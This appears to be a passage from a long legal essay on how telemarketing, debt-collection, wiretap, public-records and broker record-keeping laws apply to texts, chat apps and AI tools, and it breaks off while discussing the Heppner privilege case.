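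The Court then considered why Congress had regulated autodialers. Random dialing could ring emergency lines, and sequential dialing could tie up every line at a business. Neither problem arises when a company texts a number on its own list. If any device that could store and dial numbers counted as an autodialer, virtually every modern cell phone would be one. Law & Crime quoted Sotomayor as writing that such a broad definition would take a "chainsaw" to problems for which Congress had meant to use a "scalpel".

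The weakest point in the Court's reading is that people do not usually say a machine stores numbers "using" a generator. The Court conceded this but pointed to a 1980s patent for a machine that generated numbers and saved them for later. Duguid also warned that number generators would soon be obsolete, leaving the ban with little to cover. The Court replied that it could not rewrite the Act for modern technology.

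Duguid was right about the consequence, because companies now text people from lists, and Shanor, in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*, called the generator technology obsolescent. Plaintiffs next argued that software counted as an autodialer if it used a random number generator to pick the order in which it texted a list. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *Borden v. eFinancial* (2022), holding that an autodialer must generate the telephone numbers themselves.

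### Who decides what the words mean

In *Duguid*, the Court assumed without deciding that a text was a call. Two later decisions on agency power reopened the question.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* by six votes to three. The case concerned a federal requirement that herring boats pay for the government monitors they carried, and a lower court had deferred to the agency under *Chevron*. The Supreme Court relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies work, which requires courts to decide "all relevant questions of law". Judges must therefore use independent judgment, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024). They can still give weight to an agency's view, and the Court left standing its earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron*.

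*Loper Bright* alone did not free trial judges from having to follow FCC orders. The Hobbs Act sends direct challenges to those orders to the appeals courts, and many judges had concluded that they therefore had to follow the orders in private lawsuits. *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* ended that requirement in June 2025, again by six votes to three.

McLaughlin, a chiropractic practice, sued over unwanted faxes under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The FCC had ruled that the Act did not cover faxes received through an online service, and the trial judge thought the ruling was binding. That left McLaughlin with claims over 12 faxes received on a traditional machine, worth $6,000 at $500 each. The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) held that trial judges must interpret the Act themselves, with "appropriate respect" for the agency's interpretation. The Regulatory Review's *Lessons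 for Deference From the Telephone Consumer Protection Act* (2025) describes the holding as reinforcing and expanding *Loper Bright*.

The decision in *McLaughlin* helped the plaintiff because the FCC's interpretation had protected the sender. Companies soon asked judges to disregard the agency's interpretation on texts as well, which protected recipients.

### Whether a text is a telephone call

McGinley and Scher count about 18 trial court decisions after *McLaughlin* that treated texts as calls under the do-not-call provision and about 11 that did not (*Courts Divided Over Whether Text Messages Are 'Telephone Calls' Under TCPA*). Two appeals courts then took different views in 2026.

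In January 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided *Howard v. Republican National Committee*, a case about an October 2020 campaign text that carried a video of Ivanka Trump. The court reconsidered its 2009 ruling on texts and, without deferring to the FCC, again concluded that a text is a call. It reasoned that a text fits a dictionary definition from the time the statute was passed, which described a call as communicating, or trying to communicate, with a person by telephone. It added that a text makes the phone buzz or light up, so it intrudes much as a ringing phone does.

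Howard lost anyway because the video played only if the recipient tapped it. The robocall ban forbids making or initiating a call "using" a recorded voice, and the majority took this to describe how the call begins. Judge Rawlinson dissented. In *Divided Ninth Circuit Panel Invents "Choose to Listen" Exemption* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group that had filed a brief supporting Howard, accused the majority of inventing an exemption. The majority's reading fits the verbs "make" and "initiate," but it lets a sender attach any recording to a text as long as the recipient has to press play.

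In July the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, decided *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services*. The plaintiffs had received texts advertising home sleep tests after replying "STOP" or joining the national do-not-call registry. The court held unanimously that they could not sue, because a text is not a "telephone call" under the do-not-call provision.

The court relied on more than the fact that texting began after 1991. It accepted that an old word can cover new things, giving the example of "money," which now includes an electronic transfer of a paycheck, according to Burr & Forman's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Do Not Support TCPA Claim*. But dictionaries of the time defined a telephone as an instrument for reproducing sounds at a distance, so the court concluded that a telephone call had to involve sound.

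WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026) explains that the Seventh Circuit found support in the rest of the Act. Congress had defined "telephone solicitation" as a "telephone call or message", which suggests that a message is different from a call. The Act treats a fax, the nearest thing to a text in 1991, as a kind of message. In 2018, Congress added text messages to a separate provision on caller identification but did not change the do-not-call provision.

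The plaintiffs pointed out that Congress wanted to stop intrusive telemarketing. According to Burke Warren's *Text, Don't Call*, the court replied that Congress had also worried about sales calls blocking lines needed in an emergency, which spam texts do not do.

The two courts used nearly identical definitions of "call" but differed because the Seventh Circuit also looked up "telephone". That is a weak reason to exclude texts, because a dictionary entry for an instrument does not list everything people do with it. The contrast between a call and a message is a stronger reason, though a "message" in 1991 could have meant a recording. A month earlier, a federal judge in Pennsylvania had used the same phrase to reach the opposite result, reasoning that Congress meant to regulate more than voice calls and that a text is a message sent by telephone.

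Lawyers disagree about whether the appeals courts are in direct conflict. McGinley and Scher think they are, but Andrews (2026), in *The TCPA and Texts*, calls it an open question, because *Howard* concerned the robocall ban and *Steidinger* concerned the do-not-call provision. However, one of the two clauses in *Howard* uses the words "telephone call", as the do-not-call provision does, and the Ninth Circuit treated the text as a call under both clauses. The court did not need to decide that point, because Howard lost on other grounds.

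Andrews works for the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-enterprise group that has opposed the FCC's reading since at least 2020. He describes a "precedential cascade" in which courts copied one another without examining the Act's words. That is a fair criticism of some of the older decisions, but *Howard* did examine the wording. Andrews also argues that Congress has less reason to update a statute when judges do it instead.

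*Steidinger* removed the private right to sue but did not make the texts legal. The FCC can still enforce its do-not-call rules against senders, and Indiana and Wisconsin have do-not-call laws that cover texts, according to Cooley's *Seventh Circuit Holds Texts Not ‘Telephone Calls’ Under Key TCPA Provision* (2026). For someone who received two unwanted texts, though, the right to $500 for each was probably worth more than the chance that a federal agency would take up the case.

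Companies elsewhere are using the argument. By March 2026, three federal trial judges in the Eleventh Circuit (Alabama, Florida and Georgia) had dismissed claims over texts, and one of those cases is on appeal, according to Faegre Drinker's *Courts in Eleventh Circuit Find No Private Right of Action* (2026). In October, the property website Zillow asked a court to dismiss a suit, arguing that its texts were not "phone calls", according to Law360's *Zillow Seeks Dismissal Of Fresh TCPA Class Action Over Texts*.

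### AI voices

In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. On February 8, the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the robocall ban, so callers need consent to use them. It refused to make an exception for systems that converse like a live agent.

After *McLaughlin*, a trial judge could reject that ruling, but the statute's wording supports it. The Ninth Circuit has held that "voice" means audible sound, and a synthetic voice is audible. The dictionary it relied on defined a voice as sound from the human larynx, which a computer does not have, but Congress covered imitations by adding the word "artificial". Plaintiffs are already relying on the ban. Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* describes a proposed class action in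 Texas against law firms accused of seeking clients with AI-generated calls.

*Duguid* does not help a caller who uses an AI voice, because the ban on artificial voices applies however the caller chose the numbers. Suppose a company buys a list of strangers' cell phone numbers, all on the do-not-call registry, and has an AI agent contact each of them several times without consent:

| What the agent does | Does it break the robocall ban? | Can the recipient sue under the do-not-call provision? |
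|---|---|---|
| Telephones and talks in a synthetic voice | Yes | Yes |
| Sends typed texts | No, because the numbers came from a list and there is no voice | Not in Illinois, Indiana or Wisconsin; judges elsewhere disagree |
| Texts a video that plays when tapped | Not under *Howard* | Same as for typed texts |

A company can reduce its risk of being sued by having its AI agent type instead of talk, even if the agent uses the same model and sales pitch.

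### Debt collectors and "any medium"

The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977 has much broader wording. It defines a communication as conveying information about a debt, directly or indirectly, "through any medium". Email and texts easily fit that definition, but judges had more trouble with voicemail.

The Act requires collectors to identify themselves as debt collectors when they communicate with a debtor, and generally forbids them to discuss the debt with other people. If a voicemail is a communication, a collector that identifies itself risks revealing the debt to a roommate who plays the message, while one that doesn't violates the disclosure requirement.

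In *Foti v. NCO Financial Systems* (2006), a federal judge in New York held that a voicemail about "a personal business matter" was a communication under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, because its purpose was to get the debtor to call back about a debt, even though it didn't mention one. Other judges held that messages revealing nothing about a debt were not communications. In *Edwards v. Niagara Credit Solutions* (2009), a collector argued that it had not identified itself as a debt collector in its messages because other people might hear them and learn of the debt. The Eleventh Circuit answered that the Act did not guarantee collectors a right to leave messages.

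For decades no agency had general power to write rules under the Act, until Congress gave it to the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010. The Bureau's Regulation F took effect in November 2021, 15 years after *Foti*. It created a "limited-content message", a voicemail that gives a business name and a number to call without revealing that the caller collects debts. Such a message does not count as a communication, so a collector can leave one without breaking either requirement.

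Regulation F also confirmed that collectors may use email and texts. Each message must offer a simple way to opt out, and a collector that followed set procedures in choosing the address or number has a safe harbor from liability if the message reveals the debt to someone else. The Bureau presumed that more than seven calls in seven days about one debt was harassment, but did not apply that limit to texts or email. The limit is based on a clause of the Act about making a telephone ring and repeated telephone conversations. Although the Act covers any medium, the Bureau set a numerical limit only for the device Congress had named. Texts and email are still subject to the Act's general ban on harassment.

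### Wiretap law and website chat

One clause of the 1967 California Invasion of Privacy Act forbids tapping a telegraph or telephone wire. Another forbids reading a message in transit over "any wire, line, or cable" without the consent of everyone involved. Victims can sue for $5,000 per violation.

In 2022 the Ninth Circuit wrote in an unpublished ruling, *Javier v. Assurance IQ*, that section 631(a) of California's Penal Code applies to internet communications, though it is written in terms of wiretapping. Lawyers then filed large numbers of suits over the chat windows on company websites. Many companies rent chat software from a vendor, which receives a copy of what visitors type. The plaintiffs argue that the vendor is wiretapping visitors and that the company is helping it.

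A company cannot wiretap its own conversation, so these cases often depend on whether its chat software vendor counts as a separate listener. For example, a visitor might ask a shoe shop's chat window about sizes, and the vendor might store the exchange. Some judges, following *Graham v. Noom* (2021), treat the vendor as the shop's tape recorder unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes. Others, following a 2023 decision in *Javier* after the case returned to the trial court, consider the vendor a separate listener if it is able to use the conversation that way, even if it never does.

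The second test is harder on AI companies, because a company that receives transcripts could usually train a model on them. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), customers who had telephoned Verizon and other companies sued over Google software that transcribed their calls and suggested replies to the human agents. Google's terms restricted its use of the data for training, but the judge applied the second test and refused to dismiss the case because the complaint plausibly alleged that Google had the ability to use the data.

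Some judges have asked the legislature to settle the matter. In *Gutierrez v. Converse* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim over the shoe company's chat window for lack of evidence. Judge Bybee added that he would not apply the telephone-wire clause to the internet unless California's appeal courts or legislature told him to. Later that year, in a case about tracking software on an eating-disorder clinic's website, Judge Chhabria called the Act a mess that got worse with each new technology and urged California to rewrite it.

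A reform bill, SB 690, would exempt recording and interception for a "commercial business purpose". The state Senate passed it unanimously in June 2025, and the Assembly put off considering it until 2026. The exemption would stop many of the chat suits, but it would also excuse a vendor that actually mined private conversations for a commercial reason.

Federal wiretap law is generally more lenient, because one party's consent is usually enough. But a company can lose that protection if it intercepts messages to commit a crime or other wrong. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit revived a suit accusing Eyemart Express, an eyewear chain, of sharing customers' protected health information with Meta, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Revives Facebook Users' Eyemart Wiretap Suit*. The court thought the trial judge had defined health information too narrowly, so the outcome depended more on the content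 of the data than on the technology that carried it.

### What the wording changed

The provisions that name specific equipment adapted worst to new technology. Congress defined autodialers by an internal component, so the ban on using them lost most of its effect once marketers no longer needed that component. California's phrase "wire, line, or cable" still covered internet communications, but judges have had to decide how a law about intercepting messages applies to software that one party to the conversation installed.

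"Artificial voice" has lasted much better, although it covers speech and not writing. It describes what the person answering the phone hears, which did not change when language models replaced recordings. A provision can therefore be specific and still last if it describes the experience that people object to. "Telephone call" is harder to classify because it can mean either an attempt to contact someone or a spoken conversation.

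Neutral wording also caused problems. "Any medium" covered texts and email without dispute, but it also covered harmless voicemails, and collectors needed a federal regulation to resolve the resulting dilemma. The SEC's rule on brokers' communications also tends to cover too much, but brokers have had fewer chances to challenge it in court because only regulators bring cases under it and nearly all firms settle. By contrast, thousands of claims of $500 or $5,000 in a consumer class action can add up to enough money for both sides to litigate the meaning of a single word.

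State legislatures have begun to settle in their own laws whether a text counts as a call. Florida's telemarketing statute defines a sales call to include "a telephone call, text message, or voicemail transmission", and New York's includes an "electronic messaging text". A Florida company that sends spam texts therefore cannot argue that they are not calls under the state's law, though it could still argue that a notification from its own app is not a call, text or voicemail.

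## Government records, from White House email to Signal and ChatGPT

The record rules for US federal agencies are at least as broad as those for brokers, but nobody can fine an agency for losing its messages. By contrast, the SEC can fine a bank that loses its traders' texts, and someone who receives an illegal sales call can sue for $500.

The Federal Records Act of 1950 requires agencies to document their decisions and forbids them to destroy a record without the approval of the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives. A document is a federal record if an agency made or received it in the course of public business and preserved it, or should have, as evidence of what the government did or for the information in it. The definition used to list books, papers, maps, photographs and "machine readable" materials, "regardless of physical form or characteristics". In 2014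 Congress replaced the list with "recorded information".

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask an agency for its records, but it does not require the agency to keep them. It has exceptions for matters such as national security and personal privacy. In 1980 the Supreme Court refused to use FOIA to make the State Department recover notes of Henry Kissinger's telephone calls, because he had already removed them. Groups that rely on FOIA therefore also sue over record-keeping.

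### What a printout loses

In the mid-1980s the White House and the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defense policy for the president, began using email. Their messages later helped expose the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed the profits to Nicaraguan rebels. On January 19, 1989, the day before Ronald Reagan left office, the National Security Archive, a private research group, requested everything on the email systems. Together with the journalist Scott Armstrong and others, it sued to stop the government from erasing these records.

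The government replied that it had told staff to print any email that counted as a record. The Federal Records Act lets agencies throw away "extra copies" kept only for convenience, and the government argued that the electronic version became an extra copy once the email was printed.

In *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (1993), the D.C. Circuit rejected the government's argument that paper printouts of email were enough, because staff printed only what was on the screen, which often left out information in the electronic version. A message to a distribution list might show only "List A" on paper, without the names of the people on the list. The system could also log when a recipient opened a message, but the printout left that out. The judges compared the printouts to memoranda with the "to" and "from" cut off. An investigator could read what an official had written without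 learning who else knew about it, or when.

The government also argued that agencies could decide the missing details were not worth keeping. The court answered that an agency has some discretion over whether a document is a record, but cannot automatically cut parts off seven years of records. The agencies had admitted that they had never surveyed what their email systems contained. The court also required them to check periodically that staff were following the rules for electronic records, as they already did for paper. Agencies could still discard trivial messages with the Archivist's approval.

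The argument was over format, since nobody seriously disputed that an email could be a record. Format was also the issue when the SEC made storage companies promise to supply hard copies. In both cases officials had treated paper as the real record.

The case saved nearly 6,000 tapes and disks from the Reagan and Bush administrations, according to the American Historical Association, one of the plaintiffs. Its effect on the National Security Council ended in 1996, when the same court held that the Council only advises the president and so falls outside the Federal Records Act and FOIA, as Justice Connection's *What Does OLC’s Opinion on the Presidential Records Act Mean* explains. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 covers the Council's papers instead, and the public generally cannot request them until five years after a president leaves office.

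### Private accounts and phones

*Armstrong* concerned the government's own computers. In 2014 Congress required officials who create or send a record on an unofficial messaging account to copy it to an official account at the time or forward a complete copy within 20 days. Similar provisions apply to agencies and to the White House.

Securities regulators had told brokers to ban any channel whose messages they could not save. Congress instead allowed unofficial channels and trusted officials to forward the messages. This is more convenient, but the official responsible for forwarding a message may also have the strongest motive not to.

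The National Archives has tried to avoid relying on individuals to decide which official emails to keep. Under a policy called Capstone, introduced in 2013, an agency can permanently keep all the email of its senior officials and delete other employees' email after a fixed period, usually seven years. In 2023 the Archives extended this approach to texts and chat messages, but an agency can apply it only to accounts it controls.

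The same problem arose under state law in *City of San Jose v. Superior Court* (2017). Ted Smith asked the city for records about downtown redevelopment, including messages on the private phones and accounts of the mayor and council members. The city released messages from its own accounts but argued that the rest were not its records. California's Public Records Act covers writings about public business that an agency has "prepared, owned, used, or retained".

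The California Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Smith. It reasoned that a city can act only through people, so when an official writes about city business, the city has "prepared" the message wherever it is stored. The NASD had read the brokers' rule similarly when it applied the rule to messages from a firm's employees. The court also considered a message's content. An email telling a spouse that a colleague is an idiot would probably not be a public record, but one telling a manager that the colleague is mishandling a project might be.

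To protect privacy, the court let cities ask employees to search their own accounts and explain in a sworn statement why they had withheld any records. This is a sensible compromise, though it again depends on the employees' honesty.

### The Signal chat

In March 2025 senior US officials used a group chat on the encrypted app Signal to discuss air strikes on the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. The chat included Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Vice President JD Vance, according to Kunzelman (2025). Someone had mistakenly added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of *The Atlantic*, which published the chat. Hegseth had posted the times at which aircraft would take off and bombs would fall. Michigan Public (2025) reported that images of the chat showed the messages would disappear after a week.

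American Oversight, a group that seeks government documents, sued on March 25. Two days later the government agreed in court to do its best to preserve what remained of the messages from March 11 to 15. Officials took images of the phones, but the Treasury Department found only part of the chat.

In *American Oversight v. Hegseth* (2025), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused most of the group's wider requests. He found that every agency involved had a written policy requiring staff to copy messages about government business, whether serious or routine, from apps like Signal into official systems within 20 days. Under a 1991 ruling in the Armstrong litigation, private groups can sue over an agency's record-keeping policy, or over its failure to seek help from the Attorney General, but not over an employee's breach of a sound policy.

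So the strict wording of the policies helped the officials accused of ignoring them. Banks, by contrast, were still liable when their traders broke a written ban on WhatsApp.

Boasberg also concluded that American Oversight had not shown he could do anything about messages already gone. For those that still existed, he ordered the agency heads to report any chats at risk of deletion to Rubio, who was the acting Archivist and had been in the chat. He ordered Rubio to notify Congress and ask the Attorney General to act.

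In September 2025 the two sides told the court that they might settle, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Oversight v. Hegseth*. The court dismissed the case by agreement on May 1, 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Trump Cabinet, Nonprofit End Suit Aiming to Recover Signal Chat*, 2026), without a final ruling on whether the officials had broken the law. American Oversight cannot bring the same claims again.

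The White House had tried to narrow its duty to keep records. On April 1, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional. The next day the White House counsel told staff to keep texts only if they were the sole record of a decision or contained unique information. He also encouraged them to put any unique information in an email or memo.

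In *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026), Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the 2014 provision contained no exception for duplicates or informal messages. He recognized that staff would keep almost no texts under the plan, because a text was no longer unique once someone had written it up. The government argued that it was implausible that Congress meant to cover informal conversations, much as brokers had argued about instant messages before 2003. The plan also resembled the one in *Armstrong*, except that a staff member's summary, rather than a printout, would replace the original.

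On May 20 Bates ordered White House offices and staff, but not the president or vice president, to comply with the Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act*. The government appealed. Appeals judges questioned its position in October, Hallas reported in *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records* (2026). They had apparently not ruled by early December.

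### Chatbot logs as public records

The United Kingdom's Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers information "recorded in any form" that a public body holds. The magazine *New Scientist* used the act to request the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, and in March 2025 his department released exchanges from his official work. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts would help him reach a wide audience, and what terms such as "antimatter" and "digital inclusion" meant.

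The questions were harmless, but they showed what the minister did not know and where he went to find out, which his finished speeches would not. The department could release them under existing law because a chat log is plainly recorded information.

In 2025 public broadcasters in Washington State made similar requests to the cities of Everett and Bellingham and obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs. City staff had used the chatbot to draft emails, speeches and policy documents. Washington's public records law covers writings about government conduct if an agency prepared, owned, used or retained them, a condition also found in California's law.

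Archivists have also had to advise officials on what to keep. The Texas state archives told agencies to treat AI-assisted records like any others, according to Godbout, in *Navigating the Future of Federal Recordkeeping*. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), issued on August 21, goes into more detail. Using AI does not in itself create a federal record. What matters is whether the agency relies on the material, circulates it or saves it in its own systems:

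| Material | Likely a federal record? |
|---|---|
| A prompt saved in an agency system and sent to colleagues | Yes |
| Answers to research questions that nobody used | No |
| An AI summary that serves as the official record of a meeting | Yes |
| AI meeting notes kept only to jog the user's memory | No |
| A log of an employee's AI use, captured for an investigation | Yes |
| The same log, left unused in the AI system | No |

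This follows the statute, under which a document must be worth preserving as well as official to count as a record. It also spares agencies from storing every idle question from the government's AI users, who numbered more than 3.4 million in May, according to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*.

The guidance is weaker on decisions. If an official asks a chatbot whether to cancel a grant and follows its advice, that reliance counts toward making the answer a record. But the National Archives lists prompts and outputs as likely records only if someone has captured and saved them in an agency system. It adds that an agency has not necessarily "received" material that is only on a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude. An official who saved nothing could reasonably conclude that there was nothing to keep, and nobody else would know about the exchange.

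Some exchanges that count as records need not be kept for long. Under an existing schedule, an agency may destroy an "intermediary" record once it has finished the document that the record was used to create. A report on the grant might therefore survive without the prompts behind it. The agency would then lose some of what the judges in *Armstrong* wanted to save, although here the Archivist has approved the disposal in advance.

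### Enforcement without fines

The Archivist can inspect agencies, report violations to Congress and the president, and ask the Attorney General to go to court, but cannot impose a penalty. Agencies do much of the routine checking themselves, through self-assessment surveys they send to the National Archives. An employee who intentionally breaks the 20-day rule can face discipline, but the employee's own agency decides whether to impose it. Willfully destroying federal records is a crime, though prosecutors seldom bring charges.

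Fines would be awkward anyway, because a federal agency would be paying the Treasury with taxpayers' money. A judge can still threaten fines if an agency disobeys an order. In *Armstrong* the trial judge threatened $50,000 a day, doubling in later weeks, over the handling of the backup tapes and the lack of proper new guidelines. The D.C. Circuit suspended the fines before they began, then ruled that the judge should not have held officials in contempt over the guidelines, because the order had set no deadline for them.

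Some jurisdictions give requesters more help. A Washington State judge can make an agency pay up to $100 for each day it wrongly withholds a record, which gives people a reason to sue. In Britain an independent Information Commissioner can order a public body to release information. Both remedies mainly help people get records that still exist.

Lawsuits work best when they start before the records are gone, as with the Reagan tapes and the surviving part of the Signal chat. They can also change how officials handle records. American Oversight reports that its litigation forced members of Georgia's State Election Board to do business only through official email accounts and to preserve their messages.

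But somebody has to know that the messages existed. The Signal case began because a journalist was in the group by accident. Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, asked for senior officials' texts and Signal messages about deportations to El Salvador, and agencies either answered "no records found" or did not answer. A "no records found" reply could mean that officials sent no messages, deleted them or never searched their phones. The CFTC discovered JPMorgan's missing texts because a third party gave it copies, but a FOIA requester cannot subpoena the other people in a chat.

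## Financial firms' chatbots: who answers for them and what must be kept

The National Archives has told federal agencies when a chatbot exchange counts as a record. Brokers have clear guidance only on what their chatbots tell customers. Regulators have not decided whether a firm must also keep its employees' ChatGPT prompts and the responses.

FINRA first addressed communications with customers, adding two answers to its advertising FAQ on May 10, 2024. In answer D.8, it held firms responsible for what they send out, whether a person or an AI tool wrote it. In answer B.4, it told firms to supervise a chatbot's messages under the rules for the category of communication they fall into.

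In June 2024, FINRA addressed more than advertising in Regulatory Notice 24-09, *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models*. FINRA said its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool, whether a firm builds the software, buys it or finds it embedded in a product it already uses. It added that the notice created no new requirements or interpretations.

Responsibility was fairly clear, since a broker already answered for a letter no matter who drafted it. Other questions were harder, such as how FINRA's 2008 guidance on ghostwritten material applied to AI. When an interviewer asked a FINRA official named Sochard about this soon after the FAQ answers appeared, Sochard hesitated to give direction, according to Financial Planning's *FINRA officials weigh firms' use of AI, finfluencers*.

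### One answer to one customer

Under FINRA's Rule 2210, a written message is correspondence if it goes to 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days, and a retail communication if it goes to more than 25. Bloomberg Tax's *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks* concludes that a single customer's exchange with a chatbot is probably correspondence, while standard answers that reach more than 25 people are retail communications.

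| Duty | Correspondence | Retail communication |
|---|---|---|
| Be fair, balanced and not misleading | Yes | Yes |
| Supervise | Review under the firm's written procedures, which need not cover every message in advance | A senior supervisor approves it before use if it recommends or promotes something |
| File with FINRA | No | For some products |
| Act in the customer's best interest when recommending a trade (the SEC's Regulation Best Interest) | Yes | Yes |
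| Keep a copy for three years | Yes | Yes |

The bond answer would be a problem in either column because it makes a confident forecast and mentions no risks. It also recommends a sale, so the firm must meet the best-interest standard.

The firm must also keep the customer's messages, as communications it received. If the customer types "then sell them", the firm has received an instruction to trade, and its review procedures must be able to identify instructions and complaints. Rule 17a-4(b)(4) expressly includes any message that FINRA's rules on public communications cover, so these duties apply whether or not software can "communicate".

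Counting recipients works poorly when a chatbot writes a new answer for each customer. If thirty customers ask about their bonds in one month and each gets a differently worded version of "sell", those answers could count as thirty letters or one advertisement. FINRA's FAQ refers to the number of recipients but gives no test for how similar two answers must be to count as one. If they are one advertisement, a supervisor should have approved it before the first customer asked, but the text did not exist then. A firm can avoid the problem by limiting the chatbot to approved answers, or to facts, since a retail communication that does not recommend or promote anything needs no prior approval.

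### FINRA's proposal to stop requiring prior approval

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14*, published on July 9, 2026, proposes to end the requirement that a supervisor approve such retail communications before use. FINRA acknowledged that the requirement was hard to apply to AI, partly because models produce text so quickly and in such volume. Each firm would instead adopt written procedures to decide which communications need advance approval, based on factors such as how complex the product is, whether the message makes a recommendation and whether the sender has a history of problems. A firm that did not approve everything in advance would have to train its staff and check that they followed the procedures. The proposal would not change the standards for content.

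The NASD made a similar change for letters in 1998. With AI, a firm could also consider the qualifications of whoever validates or supervises the tool. The supervisor would then be judging both the messages and the system that writes them.

FINRA's figures suggest that investors may lose less from the change than it first appears. Between 2023 and 2025, its staff reviewed 172,898 retail communications that firms had filed after first use and found that 10% broke the rules, although a supervisor should normally have approved each one. But firms file only certain kinds of material, and the figures don't show how many bad messages supervisors stopped. Comments closed on September 11, 2026, and the approval requirement stands until FINRA adopts a change and the SEC approves it.

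### What employees type into ChatGPT

When regulators extended Rule 17a-4 to email, instant messages and texts, they only had to decide whether the channel mattered, because people were still communicating with each other. An employee using ChatGPT may not be communicating with another person.

Diamond and Sheridan imagine a compliance officer who drafts a procedure for reviewing employees' own securities trades over several exchanges with ChatGPT on a personal account. The firm adopts the procedure, which lacks key elements. FINRA asks who wrote it, learns that the officer kept neither the prompts nor the replies, and accuses the firm of failing to keep records and failing to supervise the officer.

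The supervision charge could succeed even if the chat was not a record, because FINRA requires firms to have a reasonable system of supervision whatever tools their employees use. The record-keeping charge depends on whether the officer and ChatGPT exchanged "communications" relating to the firm's "business as such".

The firm could argue that communication takes place between people, and that a prompt is a command, like a search of a legal database or an instruction to a spreadsheet. This argument fits the officer's opening request fairly well, since the officer could have searched for a template instead. It is less convincing once the officer starts giving reasons, as in "leave out small trades, our people never report them anyway". That prompt contains an admission that nobody would type into a spreadsheet.

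The firm might add that the procedure concerns compliance, not securities trading, and so falls outside "business as such". This argument is weak, since the firm needs such a procedure only because it is a broker. Arete Wealth Management made a similar argument about texts on compliance matters and lost at an early stage.

Diamond and Sheridan also point to the rule's mention of "inter-office memoranda and communications". They argue that the SEC would not have needed to name these if it had wanted to cover every one-sided communication. But the rule lists them after the word "including", which normally introduces examples, and the officer's exchange had two sides.

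A regulator could reply that the officer sent a message to OpenAI, whose staff may review what users type. But by that reasoning a Google search is a message to Google, and nobody has treated searches as brokers' records. The duty would also depend on where the model runs, because the officer's words would be a record if typed into ChatGPT but might not be if typed into a similar model on the firm's own servers.

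FINRA's FAQ on chatbots helps the regulator only modestly. It treats machine-written text as a communication, but that text goes to human investors.

The regulator's best argument is the purpose of the rule. The chat would show what the officer asked for, whether ChatGPT proposed the missing elements and whether the officer cut them. An examiner would want to see it for the same reason they would want to see a memo between two members of the compliance department. But purpose alone does not settle whether the rule covers the chat, since an examiner might also want to see the officer's handwritten notes, which the rule does not cover because the officer sent them to nobody.

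A simple query to a chatbot is probably not a communication. But if an employee gives reasons, receives advice and acts on it, the exchange is close enough to a memorandum that a regulator could reasonably treat it as one. Rule 17a-4 does not distinguish between the two cases. The National Archives' test would distinguish them, because it depends on what the agency did with the material.

Saurack (2026) reports in *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* that, as of July 2026, neither the SEC nor FINRA had decided whether AI exchanges count as records. Firms were moving toward treating them as records anyway, and lawyers were advising them to. Diamond and Sheridan think large fines are unlikely under the current SEC, but they advise cautious firms to allow only approved AI tools that save prompts and replies, much as brokers did with email.

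Storing prompts in bulk creates a privacy risk because employees may paste customers' details into them, and thieves could steal those details from the archive. A personal ChatGPT account that the firm cannot see is a greater risk. The SEC's Regulation S-P requires firms to notify customers within 30 days of discovering unauthorized access to their data, including at a vendor.

### SIFMA's natural-person test

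In an October 2025 letter to the SEC, SIFMA proposed excluding "any inputs into and outputs from any artificial intelligence platforms or tools" from record-keeping requirements. It argued that these are not communications between natural persons (human beings, as opposed to companies) and that no human customer sends or receives them.

The existing rule has no such test. It covers communications that "the member, broker or dealer" sends and receives, and most brokers are companies. SIFMA is therefore asking for a new limit on the rule, although it presents AI material as something that was never a communication.

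The reasoning works for the compliance officer, who was alone with the software, but not for a chatbot that serves customers, because a human customer reads its answers. SIFMA's draft rule would cover messages to customers only if they came from registered staff, which a chatbot is not. Under that draft, if a human broker texted "sell the bonds" to a customer, the firm would have to keep the text, but if a chatbot sent the same words, the SEC's rule would apparently not require a copy. FINRA's record-keeping rules might still require one.

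A narrower exclusion could protect employees' private drafting without exempting customer chatbots. FINRA has asked firms a related question about how hard it is to keep automatic messages such as balance updates, price alerts and order confirmations. Like chatbot replies, these messages are not written by a person, and FINRA assumes in its question that firms already have to supervise and keep them.

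### What *Heppner* decided

Diamond and Sheridan also cite a criminal case to support the view that prompts reach human beings. Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a former executive of GWG Holdings, of defrauding its investors of more than $150 million. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, Heppner used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to outline possible defenses, then shared the results with his lawyers. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. Heppner claimed attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between client and lawyer from disclosure to the other side.

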